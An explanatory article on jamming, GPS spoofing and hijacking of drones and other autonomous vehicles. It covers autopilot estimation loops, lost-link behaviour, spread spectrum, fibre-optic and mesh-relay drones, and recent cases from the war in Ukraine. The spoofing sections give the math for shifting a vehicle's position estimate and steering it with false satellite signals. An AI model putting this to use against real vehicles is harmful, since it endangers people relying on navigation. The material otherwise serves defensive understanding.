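# Hijacking and seizure of AI-controlled systems through electronic warfare and control-link attacks

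## What does it mean to take over a machine through its signals?

Electronic warfare is the use of radio energy to block, deceive or exploit an opponent's electronic systems, and the protection of one's own. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (Yu, Kolotylo and colleagues, 2025) traces jamming in combat back to the Russo-Japanese War, when a Russian operator transmitted over the signals that Japanese ships needed to correct their gunfire. The people receiving those signals could notice the interference and respond. A drone, a driverless vehicle or a robot boat may have nobody at the receiving end. It gets its position, orders and updates by radio, and its software acts on whatever it receives. Interference can therefore stop the machine, change its course or, in the worst case, put it under someone else's control. When the target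 is a civilian drone, most people treat the same subject as cybersecurity.

### One flight, part by part

The example in this section is a generic flight by a small drone carrying blood to a rural clinic. Such deliveries are now ordinary. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the delivery company Zipline, whose aircraft carry blood and vaccines over long distances in Rwanda and Ghana.

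*Types of drone the Regulation refers to*, a page from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), defines an unmanned aircraft system as the drone plus all the other equipment that controls and operates it. For the blood delivery, that equipment includes a ground station, usually a computer on which the operator draws the route as a series of points (waypoints) and loads it into the aircraft.

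A small onboard computer called the flight controller runs the autopilot, the software that compares the machine's estimated position with its intended position and corrects the difference. According to the documentation of PX4, an open-source autopilot, the flight controller often contains a compass, a barometer and inertial sensors (gyroscopes, which measure rotation, and accelerometers, which measure acceleration). A satellite navigation receiver, distance sensors and a camera typically plug into it.

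The control link carries commands up to the drone and brings its reports, or telemetry, back down. According to Sharifi and colleagues, the link usually runs at 2.4 or 5.8 GHz, in bands that small drones share with Wi-Fi and other consumer devices. Some drones use the mobile phone network instead, so that they can fly beyond the operator's sight. If the link fails, the autopilot switches to its lost-link behaviour, which might be to hover, fly home or land, depending on how the operator configured it.

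Some drones carry a second computer for work that the flight controller isn't powerful enough to do, mainly computer vision. It might recognise the clinic's landing pad or find a way round a new crane. The two computers typically communicate using MAVLink, an open message format that many drones also use to communicate with ground stations. According to PX4, traffic with the ground station and the cloud usually passes through the second computer too, so the computer that runs the AI often also handles the drone's external communications.

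A long-range strike drone has much the same parts but carries a warhead instead of blood. The same PX4 code also runs boats, rovers and submarines, and most of what follows applies to them too.

### The loop

All these parts serve one loop, which repeats many times a second while the drone flies. PX4 splits it into three steps. An estimator combines the sensor readings into a best guess of the vehicle's state, such as its position, speed and tilt. A controller compares that guess with a setpoint, the state the vehicle should be in, and computes a correction. A mixer turns the correction into commands for individual motors. The sensors then measure how the aircraft moves, and the loop starts again.

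It would be natural to assume that the drone simply reads its position off the satellite receiver. It doesn't, and the real method matters for everything an attacker might try. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning* sets it out for another open-source autopilot. (The article covers the first version of the filter, on which the current one builds.) Between satellite fixes, the filter works by dead reckoning:

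- It adds up the gyroscopes' rotation rates to get the aircraft's orientation.
- It uses the orientation to convert the accelerometer readings into acceleration north, east and down, and corrects for gravity.
- It adds up the accelerations to get a velocity, and the velocity to get a position.

Errors add up too. ArduPilot's developers think the filter can continue like this for only a few seconds before its speed and position estimates become too inaccurate.

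Then a satellite fix arrives. The filter takes the difference between the fix and its own prediction, and corrects itself by some fraction of that difference. In one dimension, and leaving out everything else the filter tracks, the update is

$$\hat{x} = x_{\text{pred}} + K\,(z - x_{\text{pred}}), \qquad K = \frac{P}{P+R}$$

where $x_{\text{pred}}$ is the predicted position, $z$ is the satellite fix, $P$ is the filter's running estimate of its own error (as a variance) and $R$ is the error it assumes in the fix. If the prediction has drifted for a while, $P$ is large, $K$ is close to 1 and the fix wins. If the prediction is still good, the fix barely moves it.

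Suppose an attacker forges the satellite signal so that every fix is 10 metres too far east. Take $P = R$, so that $K$ is one half. The drone is exactly on its route when the first false fix arrives, and its position estimate jumps 5 metres east. The controller, which is working correctly, steers west. Later fixes are also 10 metres too far east, so it keeps steering west until the estimate is back on the route. By then the drone is actually 10 metres west of the route. The telemetry reports the estimate, so it shows the drone on course.

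No component in this story has failed. The filter has some protection because it rejects a satellite fix that is too far from its prediction. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter (EKF)* adds that blending many sensors makes the vehicle "less susceptible to faults that affect a single sensor". But a faulty sensor tends to disagree with the others at random, whereas a forger can try to keep the false position consistent with them. And a filter that rejects every satellite fix soon has no usable position, unless another sensor, such as a downward-looking camera, can supply the correction.

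### Four outcomes

Attacks on this loop can end in four ways, which differ in how much say the attacker gains.

- Denial: the machine loses a signal it needs, and the attacker gains no say in what it does next. Sharifi and colleagues cite demonstrations in which modest interference cut the control links of commercial drones or forced them into their failsafe modes.
- Diversion: the machine goes off course, but the attacker does not choose exactly where it ends up. Livingstone (2026), in *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO*, reported Lithuania's statement that counterfeit Russian GPS signals were sending Ukrainian strike drones into NATO airspace.
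- Takeover: the attacker chooses how the machine moves or acts. In an experiment that Sharifi and colleagues describe, researchers exploited a drone's weakly encrypted Wi-Fi link to inject commands of their own.
- Capture: the attacker ends up holding the machine, or has lasting control of its software. The Iranian state broadcaster's report, Press TV's *IRGC Navy captures US MQM-170 drone intact in electronic warfare operation* (2026), is a claimed example.

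An attacker does not have to achieve these in order. If a drone loses its link and lands itself in the wrong place, whoever reaches it first can take it. The attacker has then captured the drone by denying its link, without ever steering it. So Iran's claim, even taken at face value, leaves open whether anyone controlled the MQM-170 in flight, and Iran has the most to gain from making the claim.

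An attacker can also capture an aircraft without anyone touching it. Yu and colleagues describe Maldrone, malware for a Linux-based drone. It opened a back door that let a remote attacker take control of the drone's software.

### What people mean by "hijacked"

News reports often use one word for several of these outcomes. During spring 2026, Ukrainian drones aimed at Russia's Baltic ports repeatedly flew over the Baltic states. Reuters' *Analysis-Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026) reports that in most cases Kyiv and the Baltic governments confirmed the drones were Ukrainian and blamed Russia. Drones were still straying in November, when *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reported at least four more in a single night.

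The headline of The Independent's *How Ukraine and Russia's drone war spread into Europe* (2026) had Vladimir Putin "hijacking" Kyiv's weapons in mid-air, but the article describes fake GPS signals that make aircraft veer off course, which is diversion rather than hijacking. In the article, Christina Hayward of the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, thought the drift might be accidental or a deliberate provocation. Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, called it deliberate. *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, from the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, judges the claim that Russia systematically "takes over" and redirects the drones to be likely exaggerated. It finds navigation errors caused by electronic disruption more plausible in most cases.

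This disagreement is mostly about intent. Even if Lithuania is right that Russia means to send the drones into Baltic airspace, pushing them roughly that way is still diversion. Takeover would require Russia to choose the path a drone flies, and none of these reports shows it doing so.

Researchers can also use the word loosely. Yu and colleagues write that GPS spoofing lets attackers "hijack the UAV's flight path and steal it", which lumps together a method and two outcomes.

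Thomas Withington, an electronic-warfare specialist at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, distinguishes between jamming, spoofing and hijacking. Jamming is interference that stops a receiver from recovering the signal it needs. Against drones and guided weapons, it "restricts their ability to navigate properly", he said in the Financial Times' *How GPS warfare is playing havoc with civilian life* (2024). Spoofing transmits a counterfeit signal that the receiver accepts as genuine. Its purpose is to "create deception", he said in PBS's *What to know about Russia's GPS jamming of a European official's plane*. Hijacking goes further, because the attacker gains access to the weapon itself and then flies it wherever they like, as he describes in Forces News' *New electronic warfare arms race to hijack enemy drones*.

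Withington considers hijacking "fiendishly challenging". The attacker has to obtain the system's code, understand it well enough to take control, and then make the machine follow commands. A software patch can undo this work. He expects AI to speed up the code-breaking, which might give an attacker a brief opening on the battlefield. There is little public evidence because states that can do this don't want to discuss it. The one "tantalising clue" he cites is the US RQ-170 drone that Iran put on display in 2011.

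The distinction between jamming, spoofing and hijacking is useful when reading the news, but it mixes what an attacker transmits (jamming and spoofing) with what an attacker achieves (hijacking). The same transmission can have quite different results. Withington says in New Scientist's *Ukraine will spoof GPS across the country to stop Russian drones* that much spoofing merely feeds drones wrong timing information, which confuses them without leading them anywhere. The difficulty of hijacking also varies greatly with the target. "Fiendishly challenging" sounds right for a well-protected military aircraft, but it fits less well with the Wi-Fi experiment, where the weak point was an old encryption scheme long known to be easy to break. Still, Forces News points out that even a hobby drone may have its own proprietary code and safeguards, so a cheap drone isn't necessarily easy to hijack.

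### Which signals a machine can do without

What an attacker can achieve also depends on how much the machine does for itself, but the word "autonomous" is a poor guide to this. Unmanned Aerial Online (2026) warned buyers in September that on a specification sheet it can mean anything from flying between waypoints to making mission-level decisions under pressure. The EU regulator defines the term more firmly in EASA's *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?*. Under its definitions, an automatic drone flies a route that its operator fixed beforehand, and a remote pilot must be able to step in when something unforeseen happens. An autonomous drone completes a safe flight without a pilot and uses AI to handle unforeseen events. Drones that a person steers throughout are a third kind, and the three kinds have rather different needs.

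The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a type now common at the front in Ukraine, steers remotely by the live picture from its camera. The drone can fly without satellite navigation as long as the picture is good enough to navigate by, but it still needs a control link. One way to protect that link is to replace radio with fibre-optic cable. According to *Russian Drone Warfare Destruction Development Defence and Deterrence* (2025), Russia was the first to guide FPV drones through such cable, which resists jamming where a radio link does not.

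A pre-programmed drone has the opposite needs. It can fly its whole route without contact with an operator if nothing unexpected happens, but it must be able to determine its position. Sharifi and colleagues note that most small drones rely on GPS alone to follow waypoints, stay inside permitted areas and return home. Returning home is also a common response to losing the control link, so the fallback for a lost link often depends on GPS. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, which makes them easier to forge. Livingstone identifies Ukraine's long-range drones as the most exposed to Russian spoofing.

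An AI-guided drone can in principle fly without a control link or satellite navigation. If its computer can find the way and recognise the destination from camera images, it may still be able to navigate when an attacker jams the link and forges the satellite signals. The attacker can also try to fool the cameras, however. EASA defines an autonomous drone by the absence of a pilot, so a drone could meet the definition while taking its position only from GPS, and would then still be vulnerable to forged signals.

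### Three ways in

The attacks can be sorted by which part of the loop they corrupt. False or missing position signals corrupt the machine's estimate of its position. False commands change the setpoint, which is where the machine should be. Blocked commands leave the machine following an old setpoint or its lost-link behaviour. Attacks through networks and software can leave the estimate and the setpoint alone and alter the program that compares them, through the ground station, the maker's cloud service or an update.

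Militaries increasingly mix these routes. Withington (2025), introducing a trade supplement on electronic warfare, describes units that can deliver malware by radio alongside their ordinary jamming. The routes still differ in reach. Forging satellite signals requires a transmitter within range of the target, though that range can be long. Lithuania put it at 450 kilometres for the Russian spoofing transmitters it was tracking in May 2026. An attacker who gets into the network behind a fleet may need no transmitter and could reach every machine it serves.

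## What happens when a machine's signals are jammed, and what keeps a link working?

A radio receiver picks up noise along with the intended signal, some of it from its own electronics and some from other transmitters on the same frequencies. It can recover a message only while the signal is strong enough relative to the noise, and a jammer adds noise. The jammer's operator doesn't have to read the message or break any code, so jamming is much easier than hijacking.

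Interference that resembles a drone's signal is harder to separate from it than plain noise. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" compares the drone's link to a rap song playing from a speaker. The crudest way to drown it out is with a much bigger speaker, but a listener may still pick out some of the words. Secret would rather play a second rapper at the same speed as the first.

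### Power and distance

In free space a transmission spreads over an ever larger sphere, so at twice the distance a receiver gets a quarter of the power. That holds for the operator's signal and for the jammer's. Dividing one by the other gives the jamming-to-signal ratio at the drone:

$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{P_{\text{jammer}}}{P_{\text{operator}}} \times \left(\frac{d_{\text{operator}}}{d_{\text{jammer}}}\right)^2$$

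Here $P$ is transmitter power and $d$ is distance from the drone. The formula applies when the antennas are equal and the jammer puts all its power on the operator's frequencies. Engineers usually express the ratio in decibels (dB), where 10 dB is a factor of ten and 20 dB is a factor of a hundred.

Suppose a drone is 5 km from an operator with a 1-watt controller and 2 km from a 10-watt jammer. The jammer has 10 times the controller's power, and its shorter distance adds a factor of (5/2)² = 6.25, so the jamming-to-signal ratio at the drone is 62.5, or about 18 dB.

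A drone on its way to a defended site makes this worse by flying. The jammer usually stands near whatever it protects, so the drone moves away from its operator and towards the jammer at the same time. With operator and jammer 7 km apart and the drone flying straight from one to the other, the numbers are:

| Distance from operator | Distance from jammer | Jamming-to-signal ratio | In decibels |
|---|---|---|---|
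| 1 km | 6 km | 0.28 | −6 dB |
| 3.5 km | 3.5 km | 10 | 10 dB |
| 5 km | 2 km | 62.5 | 18 dB |
| 6.5 km | 0.5 km | 1,690 | 32 dB |

If the link fails as soon as the jammer's signal is as strong as the operator's, the operator loses contact with this drone only 1.7 km into the flight. Increasing the operator's transmitting power is an inefficient fix, because doubling the range at which a link survives a given jammer takes four times the power.

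Signals travel less predictably over real terrain than in free space because hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth block them. A drone that dives behind a tree line near its target may lose contact with its operator while still in the jammer's line of sight.

The effect of jamming also depends on which receiver the jammer is near. The drone receives the commands and the operator receives the video, so a jammer beside the target can leave the pilot with a working picture but no control of the drone.

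### Why satellite signals drown more easily

GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km up. If a satellite and a jammer 2 km from a drone had equal power and equal antennas, the jammer's signal would reach the drone 100 million times stronger (80 dB). Real satellites narrow this gap by transmitting more power than a small jammer and aiming it at the Earth, but the gap remains enormous. Most satellite navigation receivers are susceptible to interference because the signal is so faint when it arrives, according to Dułowicz, Skokowski and Kelner in *Survey on Intentional Interference Techniques of GNSS Signals and Radio Links*.

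An operator can strengthen a weakening control link by moving closer or using a stronger transmitter, but the owner of a civilian drone has neither option when a satellite signal is weak. Because everyone nearby depends on the same few satellite signals, one jammer affects every receiver in its range, including those on passing aircraft and those belonging to the jammer's user.

Jamming a drone's control link also has different effects from jamming its satellite navigation. A drone that loses its control link may still be able to determine its exact position. If it loses satellite navigation instead, it can still receive commands, but it soon can't tell where it is unless it has another source of position fixes. Losing both is much worse than losing either, because a drone's automatic response to a lost link often depends on navigation.

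### What the drone does next

Somebody has to decide before take-off what a drone will do if it stops receiving signals from its operator, and an opponent who can guess that choice can exploit it.

A multirotor set to **hover** when it loses its link stops and waits for the link to return. This is sensible if the dropout is brief, but under deliberate jamming it makes the drone a stationary target, and the opponent knows roughly how long the battery will keep it there. The drone also needs satellite fixes or a downward-looking camera to hold its position. Without either, it can stay level but drifts with the wind.

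The drone can **land** more or less where it lost the link. This limits the danger to other aircraft, and it is the only response that doesn't need satellite navigation. But an attacker can largely control where the drone lands by timing the jamming, and can be waiting there. Landing may also be the worst option if there is water, a motorway or a crowd below.

A drone that flies home when its link is jammed usually comes back within range of its operator. It also tends to fly straight to its launch point, which may show an observer where the operator is. Dułowicz and colleagues describe a rifle-shaped commercial jammer designed to make a drone land or fly home. Some drones in Ukraine instead turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal, and Secret's brigade traps them by switching its jammer on and off. A drone needs a position fix for any of these return flights, and a second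 jammer can block it.

A drone with a stored route can continue its mission after losing its link, so jamming the link achieves little at first. But nobody can change the plan while the link is down. An opponent may be able to extrapolate the route, and the operator can't call the drone back if the delivery site has closed or people have walked into the landing area. A weapon that continues its mission would strike with no one able to intervene, and states disagree about whether to allow this. The drone also needs to know its position accurately to follow the route.

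Operators can make a drone's responses to a lost link harder to exploit, for example by choosing a return point away from the launch site or having the drone climb first in case height restores the link. But three of the four responses depend on the drone knowing its position, so an attacker who jams satellite navigation as well as the control link also removes the drone's fallback.

GPS jamming brought down 46 of the 100 drones performing in a light show over Hong Kong's Victoria Harbour in October 2018, causing at least HK$1 million (US$127,500) in damage, according to McCarthy, Zheng and Tsang in *HK$1 million in damage caused by GPS jamming that caused 46 drones*. Anthony Lau, executive director of the city's tourism board, said the professional drones had built-in technology to return them to where they took off, but the interference was so strong that many "just dropped from the air".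 An expert thought the jammer must have been powerful, given how far the drones were from land. Lau had said in an earlier South China Morning Post report, *Drone display at Hong Kong Wine & Dine Festival cancelled*, that an initial police investigation had ruled out hacking.

Lau's explanation is incomplete, because a drone that loses GPS can still use its gyroscopes to stay level and descend under control. Strong GPS interference shouldn't by itself make it drop. Perhaps the drones did land themselves, but in the harbour below, or perhaps they lost their places in the formation and drifted into one another. Either would be denial in the strict sense, since nobody had to steer the drones. The return function couldn't have helped much because it needed the GPS signal they had lost.

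### Spreading the signal

The usual protection for a radio link is to use far more bandwidth than the message needs. In one form of this technique, called direct-sequence spread spectrum, the transmitter multiplies the message by a fast pseudo-random code, which smears it across a wide band. The receiver multiplies what arrives by the same code. This gathers the wanted signal back into a narrow band, but it smears the jammer's signal, which doesn't match the code, and a filter can then remove most of it. The benefit is called the processing gain:

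$$G = \frac{\text{bandwidth of the spread signal}}{\text{bandwidth of the message}}$$

GPS uses this method too, and without it a receiver couldn't pick the satellites out of ordinary background noise.

Frequency hopping also makes a link harder to jam. The transmitter and receiver jump together from channel to channel, many times a second, in an order that both know. If there are 100 channels and a jammer can't predict the order, it can put all its power on one channel, but it will hit the link only about 1% of the time, and error correction can repair that loss. If it covers every channel instead, it can put only a hundredth of its power on each.

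Spreading the signal by a factor of 100 gives a processing gain of 20 dB. In the example with the drone 5 km from its operator, the jammer was 18 dB stronger than the operator's signal. After the gain, the signal is about 2 dB (1.6 times) stronger than the jammer, so a receiver that needed 3 dB would still lose the link.

On the 7 km flight, the unprotected link failed 1.7 km from the operator. With 20 dB of gain, it lasts until the drone is 5.3 km out, or 1.7 km from the jammer. At half a kilometre from the jammer, the jamming is 12 dB stronger than even the protected link can tolerate.

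How well spread spectrum protects a link depends on the jammer. A sweeping jammer moves a narrow burst of interference rapidly across the whole band. Dułowicz and colleagues point out that it may fail against frequency hopping, because the burst and the signal may not be on the same channel at the same moment. They consider it effective against direct-sequence signals, which stay in the same part of the band. Jamming the entire band at once avoids the timing problem but takes a great deal of power. What they call intelligent jamming needs less, because an attacker who has studied the protocol interferes only with the parts that the link can't do without. A hopping link with a well-known or poorly hidden pattern may therefore get far less protection than its processing gain suggests.

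Video is harder to protect from jamming than commands because it needs more bandwidth. In the signals that Dułowicz and colleagues examined, the video channel was about 9 MHz wide, and the remote-control channel was no more than 2 MHz. Spreading that video a hundredfold would take 900 MHz, more than ten times the width of the 2.4 GHz band that small drones share with Wi-Fi. A pilot with a well-protected control channel can therefore still lose the picture, which for an FPV drone is nearly as bad as losing both.

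### Pointing the antenna

The formula assumed equal antennas. If the drone's antenna picks up ten times as much power from the operator's direction as from the jammer's, the ratio in the example falls from 62.5 to 6.25. With the 20 dB of processing gain, the operator's signal would then be 12 dB above the jammer's, up from 2 dB.

A directional antenna often suits an attacking drone, because the operator is behind it and the jammer is ahead. But the antenna has to keep pointing the right way while the drone turns, and it can't help much if the jammer and the operator lie in the same direction. Defenders can use directional antennas too. The Ukrainian system that Laichter and Moroziuk visited near the Belarusian border turns its large antenna towards different parts of the sky.

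Navigation satellites are overhead and most jammers are near the horizon, so an antenna that receives poorly at low angles removes some of the interference. This doesn't help against a jammer on an aircraft, which may be overhead too. More elaborate antennas combine several elements and adjust them continuously to reduce reception from the direction of each jammer. However, an array with $n$ elements can suppress interference from at most $n-1$ directions, so an opponent can respond with more jammers. Each element also adds size, weight and cost, which are easier to justify on a large military drone than on a hobby quadcopter.

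### Replacing the radio with a cable

Fibre-optic control avoids jamming because the link uses no radio signal. The drone carries a spool of bare glass fibre that unwinds behind it as it flies, and commands and video travel through the fibre as light. According to UNITED24 Media's *Can Fiber-Optic Drones Be Stopped?*, the cable also gives a better image and lets pilots fly into tunnels and buildings, where a radio link might fail even without jamming.

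Russia brought fibre-optic drones into wide use in 2024, and the fighting in its Kursk region gave an early indication of their value. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found that the drones contributed to Ukraine losing 25% more vehicles there than Russia did, many of them supply trucks and personnel carriers. By cutting supply roads, the drones also contributed significantly to Ukraine's withdrawal in March 2025, though there were other reasons for it.

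Ukraine has since been catching up. In January 2026, a Ukrainian officer told Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) that fibre-optic drones made up no more than 15% of all drones along the front. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reports that by September they made up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. The Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, so the share for the whole front may be well below 70%. But the rise within the Guard is still strong evidence of growing use, and deliveries have also increased. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026) reports that Ukraine delivered 374,000 fibre-optic drones in 2025 and more than 92% of that number again by April 2026.

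Gwara Media (2026) reported in May that a Ukrainian drone operator had told a national telethon that 90% of the Russian drones attacking in the Kharkiv region's combat area used fibre. This is one operator's estimate for one area, though operators there have good reason to track how many drones use fibre.

A fibre-optic drone can go no farther than its cable, and Ukrainska Pravda put the typical working range at 15 to 25 km. A spool weighs more than a kilogram, and a longer fibre makes the spool heavier and leaves less weight for the warhead. The drone is also slower and harder to fly than a radio-controlled one. The fibre can snap or jam as it unwinds, and one manufacturer said that kinking it or winding it unevenly could ruin a spool. The head of the drone service in a National Guard brigade said that many of the early drones, which soldiers had to assemble by hand, crashed for no obvious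 reason. CEPA, a US think tank, quoted a soldier from the same brigade who called the preparation time a drawback and said that vehicles sometimes get stuck when cable wraps around their wheels.

Some of these limits are easing. The Kharkiv operator said that Russia's cables had lengthened from 20 or 30 km in 2025 to 50 km in 2026. Safronov (2026), in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*, reported in November that reels of up to 100 km were on sale in Russia, though that is the advertised length and a drone still has to lift the reel. Russia is also using fibre more on the fixed-wing Molniya, which flies at an altitude of about 50 metres and is hard to detect, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

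Fibre-optic drones have no radio link to jam, so defenders have gone back to physical defences. They hang nets over roads and positions, and they post soldiers with shotguns on supply vehicles. The nets can burn, and drones lying in wait can hide beneath them. Other defences are designed to cut the fibre. UNITED24 Media relayed second-hand accounts of electrically heated tungsten wires that break a cable on contact. In September 2026, UNN's *В Україні створили загородження "Чагарник", яке за секунду перерізає оптоволокно FPV-дронів* described a purpose-built Ukrainian barrier that cuts the fibre within a second. Its developer puts the chance of a cut at 95% or more, presumably when a cable touches the barrier.

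Most civilian machines cannot safely use a cable instead of a radio link. A 20 km glass fibre trailing from a delivery drone over a town, or from a driverless car in traffic, would create more danger than it removed.

### Passing the signal along

For long-range drones, which can't drag a cable to their targets, Russia has turned to mesh networks, in which each radio can pass on traffic for the others. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) quotes Michael Bohnert of the US research organisation RAND, who compares a simple relay to a bucket brigade at a fire. A mesh is like three or four such lines side by side, with people able to pass buckets across as well as forward. If one radio drops out, the network can find another route. Bohnert calls the principle "15-year-old consumer technology" and says the hard part is making it work over long distances while everything is moving.

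Russia adopted these radios widely for long-range drones after it lost access to Starlink satellite terminals in February 2026. Its chains of radios start at ground stations near the front or along the Russian and Belarusian borders and continue from aircraft to aircraft into Ukraine. Precise remote control reaches roughly 150 to 175 km, according to *Дрони стають мережею* ("Drones are becoming a network") (Herts, 2026), an abridged translation of a report by the British consultancy Calibre Defence.

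For example, a drone attack wrecked the Inkom business centre in Kyiv on 25 September 2026, the date given in RBC-Ukraine's *Який вигляд має бізнес-центр "Інком" у Києві після атаки РФ*. Russia then released video of the strike, filmed from above. Serhii "Flash" Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, said that a jet-powered Geran-5 hit the building. Meanwhile, a second jet drone, one of the long-range Shahed type, circled at nearly 3 km, relayed radio signals for the first and sent back live video. According to ZN.ua's *Росіяни зняли удар по БЦ "Інком" у Києві*, Beskrestnov said that the relay drone then left Kyiv and destroyed a McDonald's warehouse. He said the complex operation needed precise calculation, and suggested that the two drones' operators might have been sitting next to each other.

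The seating plan is a guess, and the whole account is Beskrestnov's reconstruction. But the video must have come from a second aircraft or something equally high up, and the geometry makes a relay plausible. The distance to the radio horizon, in kilometres, is about 4.1 times the square root of the aircraft's height in metres. A drone at 100 metres can be in line of sight of a ground station about 40 km away. At 3,000 metres, the distance increases to about 225 km, enough for a relay over Kyiv to reach a station across the border.

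The relay also improves the jamming ratio for the attacking drone. Suppose the ground station is 100 km from the drone, the relay is 4 km away, and their transmitters are identical. The relay's signal arrives (100/4)² = 625 times stronger than the ground station's, a gain of 28 dB. This is more than the 20 dB from spreading in the earlier example, and the two gains together give 48 dB.

But the relay itself still has to receive commands from far away while it flies over a city that may be full of jammers. To be useful, it must also stay high, where radar can detect it, and it transmits continuously, so defenders can look for its signal. Losing it may cut off every drone that depends on it unless the mesh has another path. The modems that Russia uses cost $2,000 to $12,000 each, according to Herts, compared with a little over $400 for the cheaper Starlink terminals. Most military mesh systems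 also become much less effective somewhere between 100 and 200 km. In October, Beskrestnov suspected that Russia had got round part of the problem by hiding repeaters inside Kyiv, according to NV's *Hidden repeaters may enable online Shahed guidance over Kyiv*.

In late October, Herts reported that Ukraine still could not jam mesh links. Less than a week later, news emerged of a "dome" of jammers over Kyiv built to do that. Safronov (2026), in *Anti-MESH Dome Deployed in Kyiv to Disrupt Shahed Communications*, reported Beskrestnov's statement that the work took a few weeks and involved hundreds of sites across the city. Beskrestnov said the dome had forced Russia to pause, upgrade its drones and look for other technical solutions. The number of sites makes sense because a jammer close to the receiver needs far less power than a distant one. It also suggests how many jammers it takes to protect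 one city against one type of link.

By 2 December Kyiv had two domes, one against satellite navigation and one against radio control. That day a Russian drone attack killed at least nine people in the city and injured 49. In UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, Beskrestnov said that the drones were now flying on onboard guidance and hitting Kyiv practically "at random". Jamming had apparently kept the Russian operators from aiming the drones, but the drones still reached the city with fuel and a warhead. In *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen* (Stanovych, 2026), he said that electronic warfare can neither shoot down nor redirect such drones, and that the missiles that work against them are all imported. The claim that the domes work comes largely from Beskrestnov, who advises the government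 that built them, though he also acknowledged these limits.

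## Can false satellite signals steer a vehicle where an attacker wants?

Spoofing replaces a machine's position fixes with false ones, which the autopilot then steers by, whereas jamming only blocks the fixes. An attacker can push a drone off course by spoofing fairly easily, but steering it to a chosen place is much harder, mainly because the attacker has to keep track of the drone's true position.

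### Position from timing

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its own repeating code, along with the time and the details of its orbit. The receiver generates the same code and shifts its copy until it lines up with the received signal. The shift shows when the signal arrived, and the receiver compares that with the time of transmission to calculate its distance from the satellite. The signal travels at the speed of light, so a timing error of one microsecond (a millionth of a second) makes the calculated distance wrong by about 300 metres.

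A small receiver can't carry a clock that accurate. But its clock error is the same for every satellite, so the receiver can solve for the error along with its position. Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues (2025), in *GNSS-WASP*, write the calculation as a set of equations of the form

$$\rho_j = \lVert P - S_j \rVert + c\,\delta t$$

where $\rho_j$ is the measured distance to satellite $j$, $S_j$ is that satellite's position, $P$ is the receiver's position, $c$ is the speed of light and $\delta t$ is the clock error. $P$ has three coordinates, so there are four unknowns, and the receiver needs at least four satellites.

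These equations don't depend on who sent a signal or which direction it came from. To move a receiver's calculated position 10 metres east, a forger has to make the counterfeit signal for a satellite low in the east arrive 33 nanoseconds early, and the one for a satellite low in the west arrive 33 nanoseconds late. The signal for a satellite directly overhead needs no change.

A forger can imitate every satellite in view with one transmitter. Counterfeit signals from a single antenna all take equally long to reach the receiver, and the position equations treat that shared delay as an error in the receiver's clock. The drawback is that every receiver in range calculates the same false position, wherever it is.

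Civil satellite navigation is open to anyone with a receiver, so its codes are public. Noh, Kwon and colleagues (2019), in *Tractor Beam*, note that civil GPS signals are neither encrypted nor authenticated. Forging them used to take rare expertise. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, estimated that more than 100 university researchers worldwide could build a sophisticated spoofer from scratch in a year of dedicated work. By 2025, according to Tibaldo and colleagues, free software and inexpensive radios could generate false signals. However, a false signal that deceives a receiver may not do so smoothly.

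### Abrupt and aligned spoofing

In an abrupt attack, which Noh and colleagues call "hard" spoofing, the counterfeit signal is stronger than the real one but doesn't match it. At first it acts like jamming and makes the receiver lose its lock on the satellites. The receiver then searches from scratch and locks on to the counterfeit, which typically takes tens of seconds. The drone's software can detect this gap, but tall buildings that block the sky cause similar gaps, so a gap is weak evidence of an attack.

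An aligned attack ("soft" spoofing) starts with counterfeit signals that match the true ones in timing and content but are too weak to have any effect. The attacker raises their power until the receiver follows them instead of the true signals, and then gradually changes their timing. The receiver never loses its lock, and its calculated position drifts away from the true position without a jump.

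The false signals have to match the real ones at the target's antenna to within a few metres, so the attacker needs to know where that antenna is. This is manageable when the drone is hovering in plain view, but tracking a fast drone accurately from several kilometres away is difficult. An abrupt attack doesn't require this match, so an attacker can use it on everything in range with one powerful transmitter.

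### Why a false position moves the vehicle

When satellite fixes are 10 metres too far east, the autopilot moves the drone 10 metres west, as an earlier example showed. The same holds for any offset. Let $p$ be the drone's real position, $b$ the false offset that the attacker has added, and $w$ the waypoint. The autopilot keeps correcting until $p + b = w$, so the drone settles at

$$p = w - b$$

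Suppose the drone is hovering over a clinic and the attacker makes the offset in its reported position grow eastward at 1 metre per second for 60 seconds. The autopilot responds as if a wind from the west were pushing the drone east, and the drone ends up 60 metres west of the clinic. The same relation holds for vehicles that don't fly, and *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* (Bhatti and Humphreys, 2017) applied it to ships.

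If the drone is following a route, $w$ changes with time, and so does the place where the attack puts the drone. An attacker who wants it to follow a path $q$ has to supply the offset $b = w - q$, which requires knowing or inferring the route. An attacker who doesn't know the route can only divert the drone, choosing how far and in which direction it strays but not where it ends up.

The attacker also has to watch the real drone and adjust the false position as it moves, a harder requirement that the formula omits. A spoofer's antenna broadcasts a position, not an offset from the drone's true position. Suppose the attacker wants the drone to stop 60 metres west of the clinic and transmits a fixed position 60 metres east of it. The drone flies west to correct the error, but its fixes still put it 60 metres east however far it has flown, so it keeps going until something stops it.

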